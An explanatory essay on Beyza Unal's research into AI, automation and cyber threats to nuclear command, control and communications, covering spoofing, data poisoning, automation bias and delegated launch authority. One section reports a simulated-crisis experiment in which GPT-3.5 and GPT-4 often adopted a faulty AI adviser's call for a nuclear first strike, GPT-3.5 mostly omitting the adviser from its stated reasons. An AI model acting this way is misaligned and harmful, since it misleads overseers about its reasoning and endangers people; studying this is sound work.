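# Beyza Unal on artificial intelligence and new technology in nuclear command, control and communications

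## Beyza Unal's work and how a nuclear launch decision is made

Beyza Unal is a researcher on nuclear weapons policy and cybersecurity. After doctoral studies at Old Dominion University in the United States, she worked in the Strategic Analysis Branch of NATO's Allied Command Transformation. Her subjects there included technology-enhanced decision-making and the cybersecurity of the alliance's space-based strategic systems, according to Secure World Foundation's profile *Dr. Beyza Unal* (last updated December 2021). She then joined Chatham House, a policy institute in London, where she was a research fellow in January 2018, later a senior research fellow, and by December 2021 deputy director of the International Security Programme. She moved from there to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), where she was Head of the Science and Technology Unit in October 2025, according to UNODA's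 *United Nations Youth4Disarmament Forum hosts Expert Panel* (2025).

Much of her work concerns nuclear command, control and communications (nuclear C3, or NC3), which comprises the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. She and her co-authors argue that digital systems benefit nuclear forces but also create new ways for errors and intruders to mislead the people in charge. They want human judgment to remain part of decisions on nuclear use as automation and artificial intelligence (AI) spread.

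### The texts and how much they say about AI

Two Chatham House papers contain most of the argument. Unal wrote both with others, so the views in them are shared. *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018) examines how an attacker could reach nuclear weapons through communications, suppliers, software and staff. Patricia Lewis was then research director of the department where Unal worked, and had earlier directed the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The paper builds on a 2017 chapter by the same pair, which identified thirteen parts of a nuclear weapons system that an attacker might target, from the links between command centres to weather data. The 2018 paper covers AI and automation in three paragraphs on one of its 24 pages, with a few passing mentions elsewhere.

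Unal was the lead author of *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022), written with Julia Cournoyer, Calum Inverarity and Yasmin Afina. The paper gives more attention to the people who read the screens. In about fifty pages, it applies psychology and the study of complex systems to three nuclear scares, two from 1983 and one from 1995. AI appears in two lists of technologies that complicate decision-making. The longest discussion of it, about a page, is in the lessons from a Soviet false alarm, where Unal and colleagues call greater automation "inevitable" and ask for human oversight of it.

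Afina, Inverarity and Unal also wrote a Chatham House paper on NATO's nuclear weapon systems to better inform the public about cyber risks to them. The one text wholly about AI is *Governance of artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a 2024 UNODA paper by Unal and Ulysse Richard. It covers military AI in general, including weapon systems and decision-support tools, and in its summary Unal and Richard warn that the technology has developed faster than the safeguards. The 2018 and 2022 papers remain the main record of her views on nuclear command.

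Unal discussed AI as part of two broader public talks in 2025. Youth4Disarmament's *Youth Leaders Map the Nuclear–AI–Cyber Nexus and Call for Action* (2025) reports her saying at a UN webinar in July that AI, quantum computing and cyber technologies increasingly share infrastructure with nuclear C3. At the October panel, she spoke about outdated equipment, fragile supply chains and the mismatch between the speed of cyber technology and the time needed to add anything new to an existing nuclear system.

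Unal made these remarks as a UN official on a UN platform, so they may give the position of her office, whereas Chatham House prints a notice in its publications that the opinions are the authors' own. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026), from the news agency Inter Press Service (IPS), describes the UN's "firm stance" that humans, not machines, must decide on nuclear use. Unal was committed to that idea before she took her UN post, however. In 2018, she and Lewis wrote that human responsibility should stay in the working relationship between people and machines.

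### From warning to order

Unal and Lewis take the United States as their main example of how a warning leads to a launch order. The process starts with an early-warning system of satellites, radars and analysis centres that detect and report missile launches. Satellites pick up the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and radars find the missile later, once it has climbed above their horizon.

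The sensor readings go into a warning and attack-assessment structure called ITW/AA. It includes the sensors, intelligence centres, weather support centres, space control centres and a missile warning centre. Analysts there have to establish whether the sensors have detected any missiles and, if so, how many and where they are heading.

The next step is confirmation. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, at least two independent kinds of source, such as satellite and radar, must agree before an event counts as one that may call for a nuclear response. This reduces the risk of acting on a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that each kind of sensor gives a false alarm in one watch out of 1,000. If the faults are independent, both sensors will be wrong in the same watch about once in a million watches (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). The calculation fails if a single cause can affect both, such as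 an intruder who feeds false data into each channel. Even when sensors agree, they may not identify the object. In 1995 Russian early-warning sensors correctly detected a rocket, which turned out to be on a Norwegian research flight.

If the confirmed data show an attack, a missile threat conference brings together senior leaders, the secretary of defense and US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Unal and Lewis give no figure in minutes for this stage and say only that the response time would be limited. The president and the secretary of defense form what the paper calls the National Command Authority, with the president as the final authority. The president therefore relies on an assessment that sensors, software and analysts have already produced, and has little time to question it.

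A decision to launch goes out as an emergency action message. American forces receive it over a mixture of fixed and mobile routes, on the ground and in space. Some of these routes should survive an attack, but others probably would not. Codes show that the order is genuine, and a system called a Permissive Action Link manages the codes that lock and unlock weapons. The message must reach land-based missiles, bombers and submarines. A submerged submarine can receive one-way messages at very long wavelengths, but to reply it has to surface or raise an antenna in shallow water, which may give away its position. According to Unal and Lewis, the US Navy accepts this risk when a launch order arrives at an unexpected time, and the crew must surface and validate it.

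Data pass through software at every stage, although designers keep some analogue routes as a back-up. Unal and Lewis do not say where AI might be used at each stage, so the right-hand column of the table below is inferred from the work each stage involves. It does not describe equipment known to be in service.

| Stage | Data that software already handles | Where AI could be added |
|---|---|---|
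| Detection | Satellite and radar readings | Separating a launch from sunlight, weather or other background |
| Assessment | Tracks, intelligence reports, weather and space data | Classifying objects, sorting reports, estimating targets |
| Confirmation | Readings from two kinds of sensor | Scoring how well the two sets agree |
| Conference and decision | Summaries for leaders, links between them | Suggesting options, predicting an adversary's reply |
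| Order to forces | Codes and message traffic | Routing messages around damaged links or, at the extreme, issuing the order |

The last row also shows why Unal treats AI as one technology among several. The codes protect an order only as long as nobody can break the encryption, and that threat need not involve AI. In July 2025 she named quantum computing as a threat to the encryption behind both launch protocols and early-warning transmissions.

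### Automation, machine learning, decision support and delegation

Discussions of AI in nuclear command often mix up how a piece of software works with how much authority it has.

Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that programmers wrote beforehand. For example, a warning computer might raise an alarm whenever a satellite detects a flash above a certain brightness. Unal and colleagues suggest that programmers could also include strategic considerations, such as the number of incoming missiles, since a first strike with only five would be illogical. But they think programmers cannot anticipate every possible outcome.

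A machine learning system derives its rule from examples. Unal and Lewis describe machines that decide "based on learning from experience rather than on pre-programmed responses". The programmer doesn't have to list every case, but a system trained in one environment may fail in another, a robustness problem that the 2022 paper raises. The problem looks especially hard for nuclear warning because no country has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack. Training examples would have to come from test launches and simulations, and nobody could be sure how closely a real attack would resemble them.

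The other distinction is between supporting a decision and delegating it. A decision-support system sorts data, assesses a situation or suggests options to a person who then decides. Delegation means handing a decision, or a step in it, to an automated system in advance. Neither depends on a particular kind of software. A learning system that marks odd radar tracks for an analyst is AI without delegated launch authority. Observers believed that Perimeter, a Soviet back-up command system from the Cold War, would answer a nuclear strike automatically, although it predated today's machine learning by decades. The facts are uncertain, and Unal and Lewis cite a retired colonel of the Russian missile forces who said that the system was never fully automated and that only the crew could carry out the launch order.

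Delegation to machines can also be limited to a small step, such as passing on a warning. During the Soviet false alarm of 1983, by one account, the computers sent the alert to the General Staff before the duty officer had assessed it. No machine had authority to launch weapons.

Within a few sentences, the 2018 paper moves from autonomous systems that rely on AI to automation bias (believing a machine's output without questioning it) and then to "pre-delegating decision-making". Its firmest objection is to taking responsibility away from people, not to all AI in nuclear C3, and the same page says that AI could improve cybersecurity. A ban on delegated launch decisions would therefore meet that objection but would not cover most of the table's right-hand column, including the tools that shape what a president believes is happening.

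Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, made a related point on the October 2025 panel with Unal. According to UNODA's summary, he thought states could easily avoid putting AI into nuclear C3 itself, but saw a vulnerability in its use in the wider process of nuclear decision-making. For example, an intelligence agency might use a language model to summarise reports about an adversary's troop movements. The model would be separate from the launch system, but its summary could still reach the missile threat conference.

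### Strategic stability

Unal and Lewis warn that nuclear modernisation based on new military capabilities or more automation will affect "strategic stability". They do not define the term, which usually means that no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for new arms. They expect such policies to create conditions for both escalation and an arms race.

Nuclear C3 matters to the first half because deterrence depends on being able to retaliate. A government that trusts its warning system and its links to its forces can wait and check an alarm, but if it fears losing those links in the opening minutes, it has a reason to act before it is sure. The second half works more slowly. If one state automates to gain speed, its rivals may do the same to avoid being at a disadvantage, whether or not the first system works well. The effect of AI in both cases depends on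 what the tool does. A tool that filtered out false alarms would make waiting easier, while one that mainly sped up the other side's response would make it harder.

AI can also disturb this balance from outside the command system. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divide their risk assessment into three parts: nuclear C3; the nuclear balance and the credibility of a second strike; and non-nuclear weapons that use AI. Software that helped a navy track submarines would belong in the second part, and it could frighten an adversary without changing any launch procedure. Unal's two main papers concentrate on nuclear C3.

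### How far the American example reaches

Nine states have nuclear weapons, but Unal and Lewis say their account of command and control relies mainly on American information because that is what is available. They ask for a later study of all the nuclear-armed states. The gap seriously weakens any general claim about AI, since each state has its own C3 system and the same software could affect each one quite differently.

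Outsiders know more about Russia's launch procedure than about any other country's except the United States', but they still disagree on who can order a launch. Unal and colleagues describe three briefcases, held by the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and report that scholars disagree on whether a launch order needs all three or just one. According to one analysis they cite, a warning signal goes first to the early-warning radars for verification and then to the president, who decides with military advice, a sequence that looks much like the American one. But a good deal of the evidence dates from Soviet times, and Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces whom they quote, wrote in March 2022 that "we don't know" whether the president can launch alone.

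## False data and the loss of trust in nuclear systems

Whoever has the authority to order a nuclear launch, in Moscow or in Washington, has to base that decision on information that comes through machines. Unal and Lewis's 2018 paper is about this dependence. They argue that digital technology has made existing nuclear risks worse, though they do not claim that cyberattack is the main danger.

### From old equipment to mistaken decisions

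The argument starts with the first nuclear weapons systems, which engineers designed when computers could do very little and with little thought to hostile software. Many of the assumptions behind today's nuclear strategies come from the same period. Deception was already common then. In the early 1960s the United States fed false images to Soviet air-defence radars in Cuba to test how good the radars and their operators were. Digital deception has since been added to these electronic methods.

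States have put digital parts into their nuclear forces, and each new part may give an intruder another way in. Private companies develop and manage much of this technology in the United States and Britain, and a contract can commit a military to software that is obsolete before the work ends. Unal and Lewis cite press reports that HMS Queen Elizabeth, then Britain's newest aircraft carrier, had a version of Windows XP in its control room. The Ministry of Defence replied that its systems were up to date.

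The next premise is that leaders depend on data they can hardly check, as the American launch procedure shows. A system that works well in normal conditions may also behave differently under stress, when leaders would need it most.

Unal and Lewis conclude that leaders who believe false data may launch by mistake. They also conclude that if leaders suspect their data, they may lose confidence in the warning system, in their links to their forces or in the weapons themselves, which undermines deterrence. Allies who rely on another country's nuclear weapons would have reason to doubt its promises too.

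The premise that more digital parts mean more risk needs qualifying. Jacquelyn Schneider, a specialist in cyber operations at the Hoover Institution in California, lists the 2018 paper among the warnings about hackable nuclear forces. She complains that much of this literature rests on unfounded guesses about what attackers can do and how leaders would react. Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the risk depends on the shape of the network, which would make the number of ways in a poor measure of it. A warning system with many sensors and several routes between them can lose some and keep working, so extra digital parts may make it sturdier. The weak points are the few centres where all the data come together.

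The last step, from bad data to a launch, has the least evidence. Unal and Lewis cite no case in which a cyberattack brought a government close to nuclear use, and Schneider thinks the record to date shows that people are overly cautious about nuclear false alarms.

### Manipulation, jamming and spoofing

Unal and Lewis distinguish three kinds of interference. Data manipulation alters the information that missiles or their operators receive. Cyber jamming blocks a system so that information does not get through. Cyber spoofing deceives the receiver with false information that appears to come from a legitimate source. They consider spoofing the most serious because it could "hijack decision-making".

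Operators who lose a signal usually know that they have lost it, although they may not know why. *Ensuring Cyber Resilience in NATO's Command, Control and Communication Systems* (Afina, Inverarity and Unal, 2020), a Chatham House study, describes how an American base reportedly lost contact with 50 of its Minuteman III long-range missiles in October 2010. Investigators blamed the hardware, and reports suggested that vibration and heat had dislodged a circuit card. There was no attack, but during a crisis the crews and their superiors would have had to rule one out quickly. Successful manipulation or spoofing is worse in one respect, because the screens look normal and nobody has a reason to check.

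The 2018 paper lists thirteen areas of a nuclear weapons system where such interference might take place, but does not group them. The grouping by function below and the right-hand column are inferred from Unal and Lewis's descriptions.

| Function | Areas on the list | What bad data could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Communications (4) | Links between command centres; links from command stations to missiles and their platforms; links between allied command centres; telemetry, the data that missiles send back | Whether orders and reports arrive intact |
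| Intelligence (1) | Centres that gather and interpret intelligence | What leaders believe is happening |
| Targeting and navigation (5) | Targeting data loaded before launch; targeting and navigation data from space; targeting data from ground stations; weather data; positions of launch platforms such as submarines | Where a weapon goes |
| Production and transport (2) | Laboratories and assembly plants; transport | Whether a weapon works as designed |
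| Autonomous machines (1) | Robotic systems in the strategic infrastructure | Depends on the machine's task |

The largest group of entries on the list concerns where a weapon goes, and early-warning satellites and radars have no separate entry. The list therefore gives more support to the worry that weapons might not work than to the worry about a false alarm. Unal and Lewis give all thirteen entries equal weight because, in their view, a successful attack on any of them could compromise an entire system. That seems too strong, since corrupted weather data might spoil a missile's accuracy but would hardly persuade a president that an attack had begun. They do ask for a later study to rank the threats.

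Their argument about false alarms depends instead on the warning network, which they discuss separately. They write that if an intruder compromised some of the network's main centres, the least harm would be a loss of confidence in dual phenomenology, the rule that two independent kinds of sensor must agree.

At the illustrative false-alarm rates used earlier, two independent sensors both give a false alarm about once in a million watches. If both report over the same link, and a fault in that link makes both show an attack in, say, one watch in 10,000, this happens about 101 times in a million watches, and the link causes 100 of those cases. A third sensor on the same link would hardly help. An intruder who controlled the link would remove the protection that multiple sensors provide, and could choose when to do so, perhaps during a crisis when an attack already seemed plausible.

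### Intrusions that nobody notices

Hostile software can stay inactive until a certain event, such as a launch order. Unal and Lewis write that a victim may not discover a successful operation for days or years, "or perhaps ever". The possibility of such software affects planning even if the software never does anything. A government that searches its systems and finds nothing cannot be sure they are clean, so it cannot be sure its forces would obey an order. It might respond by buying more weapons, keeping forces on higher alert or relying less on the suspect system. In a March 2018 article for Chatham House's magazine, Unal argued that the mere suspicion of unreliable weapons should make governments rethink how leaders react to cyber risks in a crisis (quoted in Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *In the News*, 2018).

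A different problem arises if one state secretly disables part of another's nuclear force and the victim suspects nothing. The victim still trusts its deterrent and refuses to back down. The attacker believes that the victim cannot retaliate and pushes harder, but the victim may have repaired the fault or kept other weapons working. Unal and Lewis warn that both sides could become overconfident in this way and take more risks.

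The attacker cannot easily correct the victim's mistake. Lindsay and Gartzke explain in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that states can advertise nuclear weapons to deter an enemy but usually have to hide cyber weapons, because an enemy who learns of one can repair the weakness it exploits. An attacker who warned "your missiles no longer work" would therefore lose the advantage.

A large wargame supports part of this argument. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 players in 115 teams act as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could cut off the rival's ability to launch, some learned that the rival had one against them, some were in both positions and some in neither. In the more violent of two scenarios, 21 per cent of the teams that had only the cyber weapon used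 nuclear weapons, as did 11 per cent of those that were also vulnerable to one, while no team without the cyber weapon did.

The players were told much the same about the weapon and the weakness, including how uncertain the effects were, but they trusted the weapon anyway. Over 30 per cent of the teams that didn't have the weapon included it in their plans for the second scenario, and teams that had it often combined it with plans to destroy the rival's nuclear forces by other means.

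Doubts about their own systems mostly made players more careful. Among players whose teams had only the weakness, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second thought it encouraged nuclear restraint. This is evidence against the idea that leaders who lose trust in their systems will rush to launch. However, some teams reacted by delegating launch authority to lower commanders or to machines, which has its own dangers.

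The game tests only part of the 2018 argument. Schneider and colleagues told the vulnerable teams about their weakness, so no team was vulnerable without knowing it, and the cyber weapon blocked launches but did not create false warnings. They also deliberately made the weapon unusually powerful. The 115 teams were divided among four groups, so the figures for nuclear use come from a handful of teams.

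### How likely an attack is

Unal and Lewis called the likelihood of attempted cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems "relatively high and increasing". Two months later, Unal wrote in *Cyber Armageddon* (2018) that an attack on these systems "would require extraordinary state-level capabilities". An attacker would need access to closed networks, perhaps through a supplier or an insider.

The two statements are compatible if most attempts fail. Many groups may try to get into a contractor's network, while only a few states could reach a working weapon and make it malfunction. The 2018 paper names hackers, criminals and terrorists as possible attackers but ranks other states as the biggest threat. Still, the statements give quite different impressions, and someone who read only the paper could easily overestimate the danger from non-state groups.

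The article is also hard to reconcile with the paper on whether states have carried out such an attack. The article sets out to explain why they have not yet done so, but the paper cites reports that the United States had infiltrated parts of North Korea's missile systems and caused tests to fail. Perhaps Unal did not count sabotage of missile tests as an attack on a nuclear weapons system, but the thirteen areas are broad enough to include it.

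The evidence for frequent attempts is mostly indirect. Unal and Lewis cite breaches at the defence companies General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin, and a reported hack of German Patriot missiles, which are conventional air-defence weapons. These cases don't show how often nuclear command systems are attacked, and Unal and Lewis admit that the probabilities are hard to quantify. They propose describing threats, weaknesses and consequences in words instead. That is reasonable, but it gives readers nothing to compare "relatively high" with.

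Unal's later work on NATO is more cautious. In the Chatham House study, Afina and colleagues report that experts disagree about how serious the threat to nuclear C3 is. An attacker would need a great deal of money, skill and time to learn how a secret system works and get past its back-ups, and might have to start again if the owner changed the configuration. Afina and colleagues suggest that civil society may exaggerate the problem while officials sometimes understate it. "False confidence and false stress are equally problematic," they write, since the first could lead to accidental nuclear use and the second to fear and wasted money. They also acknowledge that most public information on NATO's arrangements dates from the Cold War.

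Other researchers take a similar middle position. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) considers nuclear networks almost certainly among the most secure, but reports that technical experts broadly agree perfect security is impossible. In 2026 Schneider still rated the central command sites as the hardest targets, but she thought attacks on the data, and on people's trust in it, were more likely and more dangerous.

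A country-by-country study of the danger would need more cases than the 2018 paper suggests. Unal and Lewis say that nine nuclear-armed states make "at a minimum, 18 scenarios" with an aggressor and a defender. That figure counts each state once as an aggressor and once as a defender (9 × 2). Each of the nine could attack any of the other eight, which makes 72 scenarios (9 × 8). The words "at a minimum" keep the statement true, but the difference matters for planning because a North Korean intrusion into American systems has little in common with a Chinese one. Spoofing can also involve a third state that gets the blame, which raises the number to 504 (9 × 8 × 7), even if only nuclear-armed states take part.

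### What AI adds to defence and to risk

Unal and Lewis's argument about AI and cybersecurity in the 2018 paper is one sentence long. They write that AI may offer new ways to improve security and may also add "new layers of complexity and risk", but they do not explain how. They then cite Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and connect it with a Russian device that can imitate aircraft or a missile attack to fool defences. The device is an example of spoofing, and nothing in their description indicates that it uses AI. Their separate warning about automation is the more developed part of the passage.

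In the NATO study, Afina and colleagues point out that machine learning depends on large amounts of good data. Someone who corrupts the training data, a tactic called data poisoning, can corrupt the model and then the advice that commanders take from it. They also expect automated tools to help find and repair weaknesses in critical systems, and think that data analysis and simulation could help leaders who have very little time. In 2020 they wrote that AI had no part in nuclear launch decisions but was slowly entering other military decisions.

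According to Schneider, early-warning software that compares many sensors can discard a reading that does not fit and keep a usable picture when some sensors fail. But it needs data centres that gather all the sensor data in one place. Operators may also not understand how the software reaches its results, so even a small manipulation could make them distrust all of it.

A program that merged satellite and radar data would create a shared link between two channels that are useful because they are separate. It could filter out many ordinary false alarms, but if someone had corrupted it, it could also make both channels appear to confirm an attack. Whether AI made warning safer would depend a good deal on whether analysts could still see each sensor's readings without the program.

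### Technical remedies and their limits

Unal and Lewis want security by design, which means considering cyberattack from design through manufacture and maintenance. This suits new equipment best, because a military cannot redesign a missile system that is already in its silos. Most countries also buy computer chips on the world market and have little control over how they are made. Isolating systems from the internet is no substitute for security by design, since Stuxnet reached Iranian nuclear centrifuges that had no internet connection, and Afina and colleagues found that networks isolated at the design stage rarely stay isolated throughout their lives.

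Unal returned to this difficulty on the UN panel in October 2025. By UNODA's account, her remarks about outdated equipment and fragile supply chains covered the plants that produce nuclear weapons as well as nuclear C3. Slow integration, her other concern, leaves states to choose between keeping old equipment with its weaknesses and adding digital parts, which the 2018 paper warned could alter the safety of the whole system. UNODA's summary gives no examples and names no country, so the remarks show that her concern has lasted but add no evidence for it.

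The second remedy is back-ups, in particular having both digital and analogue routes for orders. They help only if the same fault cannot disable both. They also cost money, and Schneider finds that the network most resistant to attack is the least efficient and most expensive kind. If the extra routes also carry conventional military traffic, the added complexity can raise the chance of an accident. Back-ups are still standard advice, and Cournoyer (2025), in *Securing the space-based assets of NATO members from cyberattacks*, recommends them for satellites, together with secure procurement. Satellites need the protection because, as Unal (2019) pointed out in *Cybersecurity of NATO's Space-based Strategic Assets*, all of them depend on software and other digital parts.

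Stress tests have the best record of the remedies in the 2018 paper. In 1997 the US National Security Agency's Eligible Receiver exercise showed that intruders could get into military telecommunications. The military then installed intrusion-detection software, which identified a real attack within months. But a test helps only if someone acts on the result. Afina and colleagues cite a 2018 Pentagon audit of missile-defence sites, which found that a weakness discovered in 1990 had still not been fixed. Unal and Lewis also want leaders, not their deputies, to take part in exercises with unreliable information and little time.

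A government agency that knows of a flaw in common software can report it to the manufacturer or keep it secret for use against an enemy. Unal and Lewis recognise that keeping it secret also leaves the agency's own side exposed.

Unal and Lewis's last technical proposal is a set of cyber incident hotlines between governments. During a crisis, one side could report a strange reading or deny responsibility for an intrusion before the other reacted. But the government making the call would have to admit a possible weakness, and the other would have to decide whether to believe the caller. Unal and Lewis doubt that nuclear-armed governments will be open with each other about their cyber vulnerabilities, except possibly Britain and the United States, which are allies and would least need a hotline.

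## Automation bias and human control of nuclear decisions

Even a warning system that nobody has tampered with can mislead people who stop checking its output. In a short passage on automation in their 2018 paper, Unal and Lewis warn that relying too heavily on autonomous systems may cause this error, known as automation bias. Unusually, they add that "decision-making machines" can make the same error. They recommend close monitoring by sceptical people, as well as algorithms that can examine incoming data critically.

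In the passage, Unal and Lewis also object to delegation and warn of an arms race, and the support for their three claims is uneven. On bias, they cite a blog post and a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research on how people use automation. They base their objection to delegation on near misses, incidents in which error or misreading could have led to nuclear use. Lewis and other colleagues had collected these in a 2014 Chatham House report. They cite no source for the sentence on escalation and arms racing, which is best read as a forecast.

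### Evidence for automation bias

The claim about bias has the most research behind it. Psychologists were studying the problem in aircraft cockpits by the 1990s. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who did a monitoring task unaided with people who had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. The unaided group did better. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its advice even when their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted it. In a warning centre, the same errors would mean overlooking a real launch because the software raised no alarm, or accepting a false alarm as real.

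Trained crews make these errors too. Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were in the loop. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz (2026), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former Pentagon official, blames false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe.

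### A simulated crisis with an AI adviser

An experiment for an undergraduate thesis tested for automation bias in a nuclear setting. It put 113 participants in a position like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 doubted a computer's report of an American attack. They worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first with nuclear weapons.

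One group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also received a risk assessment, which they believed came from a language model trained on military material, though the experimenter controlled its content. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One of these two groups received reliable assessments in all four crises, while the other received one that was obviously wrong, rating a low-risk crisis as very dangerous.

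In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the adviser put the chance of an attack at 67 per cent and recommended a first strike. Of the people whose adviser had always been reliable, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without an adviser and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen theirs fail. These percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, so the main result is based on 11, 3 and 4 launches respectively. The difference is statistically significant, but with so few launches its true size could be much smaller or larger.

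Most participants (68 per cent) reported no significant relevant expertise, so they were a poor match for military officers. Their task also differed from that of an officer on watch, who judges an alarm and passes it on but does not order a strike. Officers might be more careful because the stakes are real, and leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But stress and data overload tend to make automation bias worse, and an officer might have seen a system work perfectly for months instead of four times.

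The launch rates therefore cannot predict what officers would do. The comparison between the two advised groups is more useful because it suggests that people stop checking a system that has never failed them and start again once it has. Instructors could include simulated failures in training to encourage the sceptical minds Unal and Lewis call for. But no group had a human adviser, so participants may have been deferring to apparent expertise in general rather than to a machine in particular.

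Two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were also given the same test, and their results are relevant to the remark about decision-making machines. Each model went through the crises ten times in each condition. In the fifth crisis, neither model launched without an adviser, but with the reliable adviser GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5's explanation left out the adviser and described the indicators themselves as high-risk. Both models are now several generations old, but the result points to a problem with the second remedy in the 2018 paper. An algorithm meant to check data may adopt another program's mistake, so designers would have to keep the two programs separate.

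### Perimeter and Kanyon

Someone with automation bias still has the authority to disagree with the machine, but delegation removes that chance for at least one step of the process. The 2018 paper has two Russian examples relevant to delegation, in separate chapters. Neither shows that a state has given the launch decision to a machine.

Perimeter, the Soviet back-up command system, came close to automating the decision to launch. According to Horowitz, most accounts agree that if the system detected a nuclear attack, it would notify the General Staff and wait for a reply. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets to transmit the order to strike the United States. Specialists disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. If this account is right, the system would have determined that an attack was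 under way and that the leadership could no longer respond. The crew would still have carried out the launch, as the retired colonel cited by Unal and Lewis insisted, but with little information beyond the system's own message.

The other example needs correcting. Unal and Lewis write that Russia "has developed an autonomous submarine", code-named Kanyon by the Pentagon, that can launch ballistic missiles, citing a futurist's website and a Russian state news agency. Kanyon, which Russia first called Status-6 and now calls Poseidon, is an uncrewed underwater vehicle that carries its own nuclear warhead to the target. It does not launch missiles. Horowitz calls it "more a torpedo than a platform" and reports controversy over whether it exists and how close it is to deployment.

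The correction weakens Kanyon as an example of delegation. A torpedo that navigates itself after a human order controls its route but not the decision to attack. Horowitz considers it possible in theory for Russia to leave such a weapon near an enemy coast for years. The concern would then return, because a crisis might depend on an uncrewed machine with perhaps a poor link to its commanders. The United States chose not to build an uncrewed version of its B-21 nuclear bomber. "I like the man in the loop," General Robin Rand, who then led the Air Force's nuclear command, said in 2016.

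Horowitz expects most militaries to share that preference because they want full control of their most destructive weapons, though he admits that Russia is a large exception. He also argues that tired, angry or badly trained soldiers make fatal mistakes, some of which an algorithm might prevent. This is a fair objection to treating human involvement as safe in itself, but a weaker argument for delegating a launch decision, because no state could test an algorithm against a real nuclear attack beforehand.

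### Whether AI makes escalation more likely

Messmer argues in Chatham House's magazine that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation. A program can recognise patterns faster than a person and analyse more of the data. Leaders would learn of a launch sooner and have more time to question the report, contact the other side and look for a way to de-escalate. If Messmer is right, some automation would reduce the time pressure that makes mistakes so dangerous.

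Unal attaches serious conditions to the use of artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications. A neural network, a kind of machine learning system, can raise a false alarm that no one can explain. She also worries that there is too little training data from nuclear crises and that operators may lack the time to challenge the program.

The extra minutes help only if people use them to check the warning. Suppose, for illustration, that a program checks its data once a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in a million checks. With 525,600 minutes in a year, it would raise a false alarm about once every two years. Its operators would see it work perfectly for long stretches and would then have a few minutes to recognise a mistake. If the thesis experiment is any guide, they would tend to trust the program after such long stretches without errors, and that trust would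 stop them from looking for a mistake.

Horowitz thinks the danger of automation bias should fall as officers learn the limits of their tools. In his model, people first expect too much of a new technology and are prone to automation bias. After some disappointments they trust it too little, even as it improves. With more knowledge and use, their expectations come to match what it can do. He and Lauren Kahn found that people who know a little about AI are especially likely to be overconfident in it. He also suggests that a little excess doubt may even be useful in missile warning.

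The model fits technologies that fail often enough for users to learn from the failures. Operators of nuclear warning systems have plenty of experience of quiet days but none of a nuclear attack, so an officer can become very familiar with a program without learning how it behaves in the situation that matters most. Simulated failures could fill part of this gap, and Horowitz himself emphasizes training.

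Horowitz also thinks that the effect of AI on strategic stability depends mainly on second-strike forces, the weapons a state could still use to retaliate after an attack. A government that trusts these forces has little reason to accept an unreliable system for speed, but one that expects to lose them may be tempted by automatic responses. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as possible cases.

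In their 2018 forecast, Unal and Lewis write as though automation leads to instability, whereas Horowitz argues that a state's insecurity often comes first and makes risky automation attractive. Automation and insecurity can also reinforce each other. If one state used AI to track another's submarines and mobile missile launchers, the second might respond with more weapons or a faster launch procedure. Faster conventional warfare could have the same effect by making leaders fear losing before they had time to decide.

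Such tracking has practical limits. A launcher can move after a sensor finds it and before a weapon arrives, and an attacker would have to hit nearly all launchers at once. Small underwater drones have limited power and cannot easily communicate, so it is hard to follow submarines continuously. Horowitz acknowledges that evidence on AI in nuclear forces is too thin to settle the question. It is therefore plausible that automation leads to an arms race under certain conditions, but nobody has shown that it generally does.

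### American plans and the human in the loop

The United States has said more than most nuclear-armed states about how it wants to use AI in nuclear C3. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), an article from the defence news site TWZ, describes a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers. Major General Ty Neuman wanted AI to process data quickly and to find the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose mentioned using AI to predict maintenance needs and spot trends in cybersecurity. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara said the president would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

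US plans also include decision support. In late 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, described AI tools that would help leaders respond to complex situations when they have little time. He wanted to give a president options within a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. In March 2026 his successor told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large amounts of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the successor's statement, which does not establish that AI is part of the launch procedure itself.

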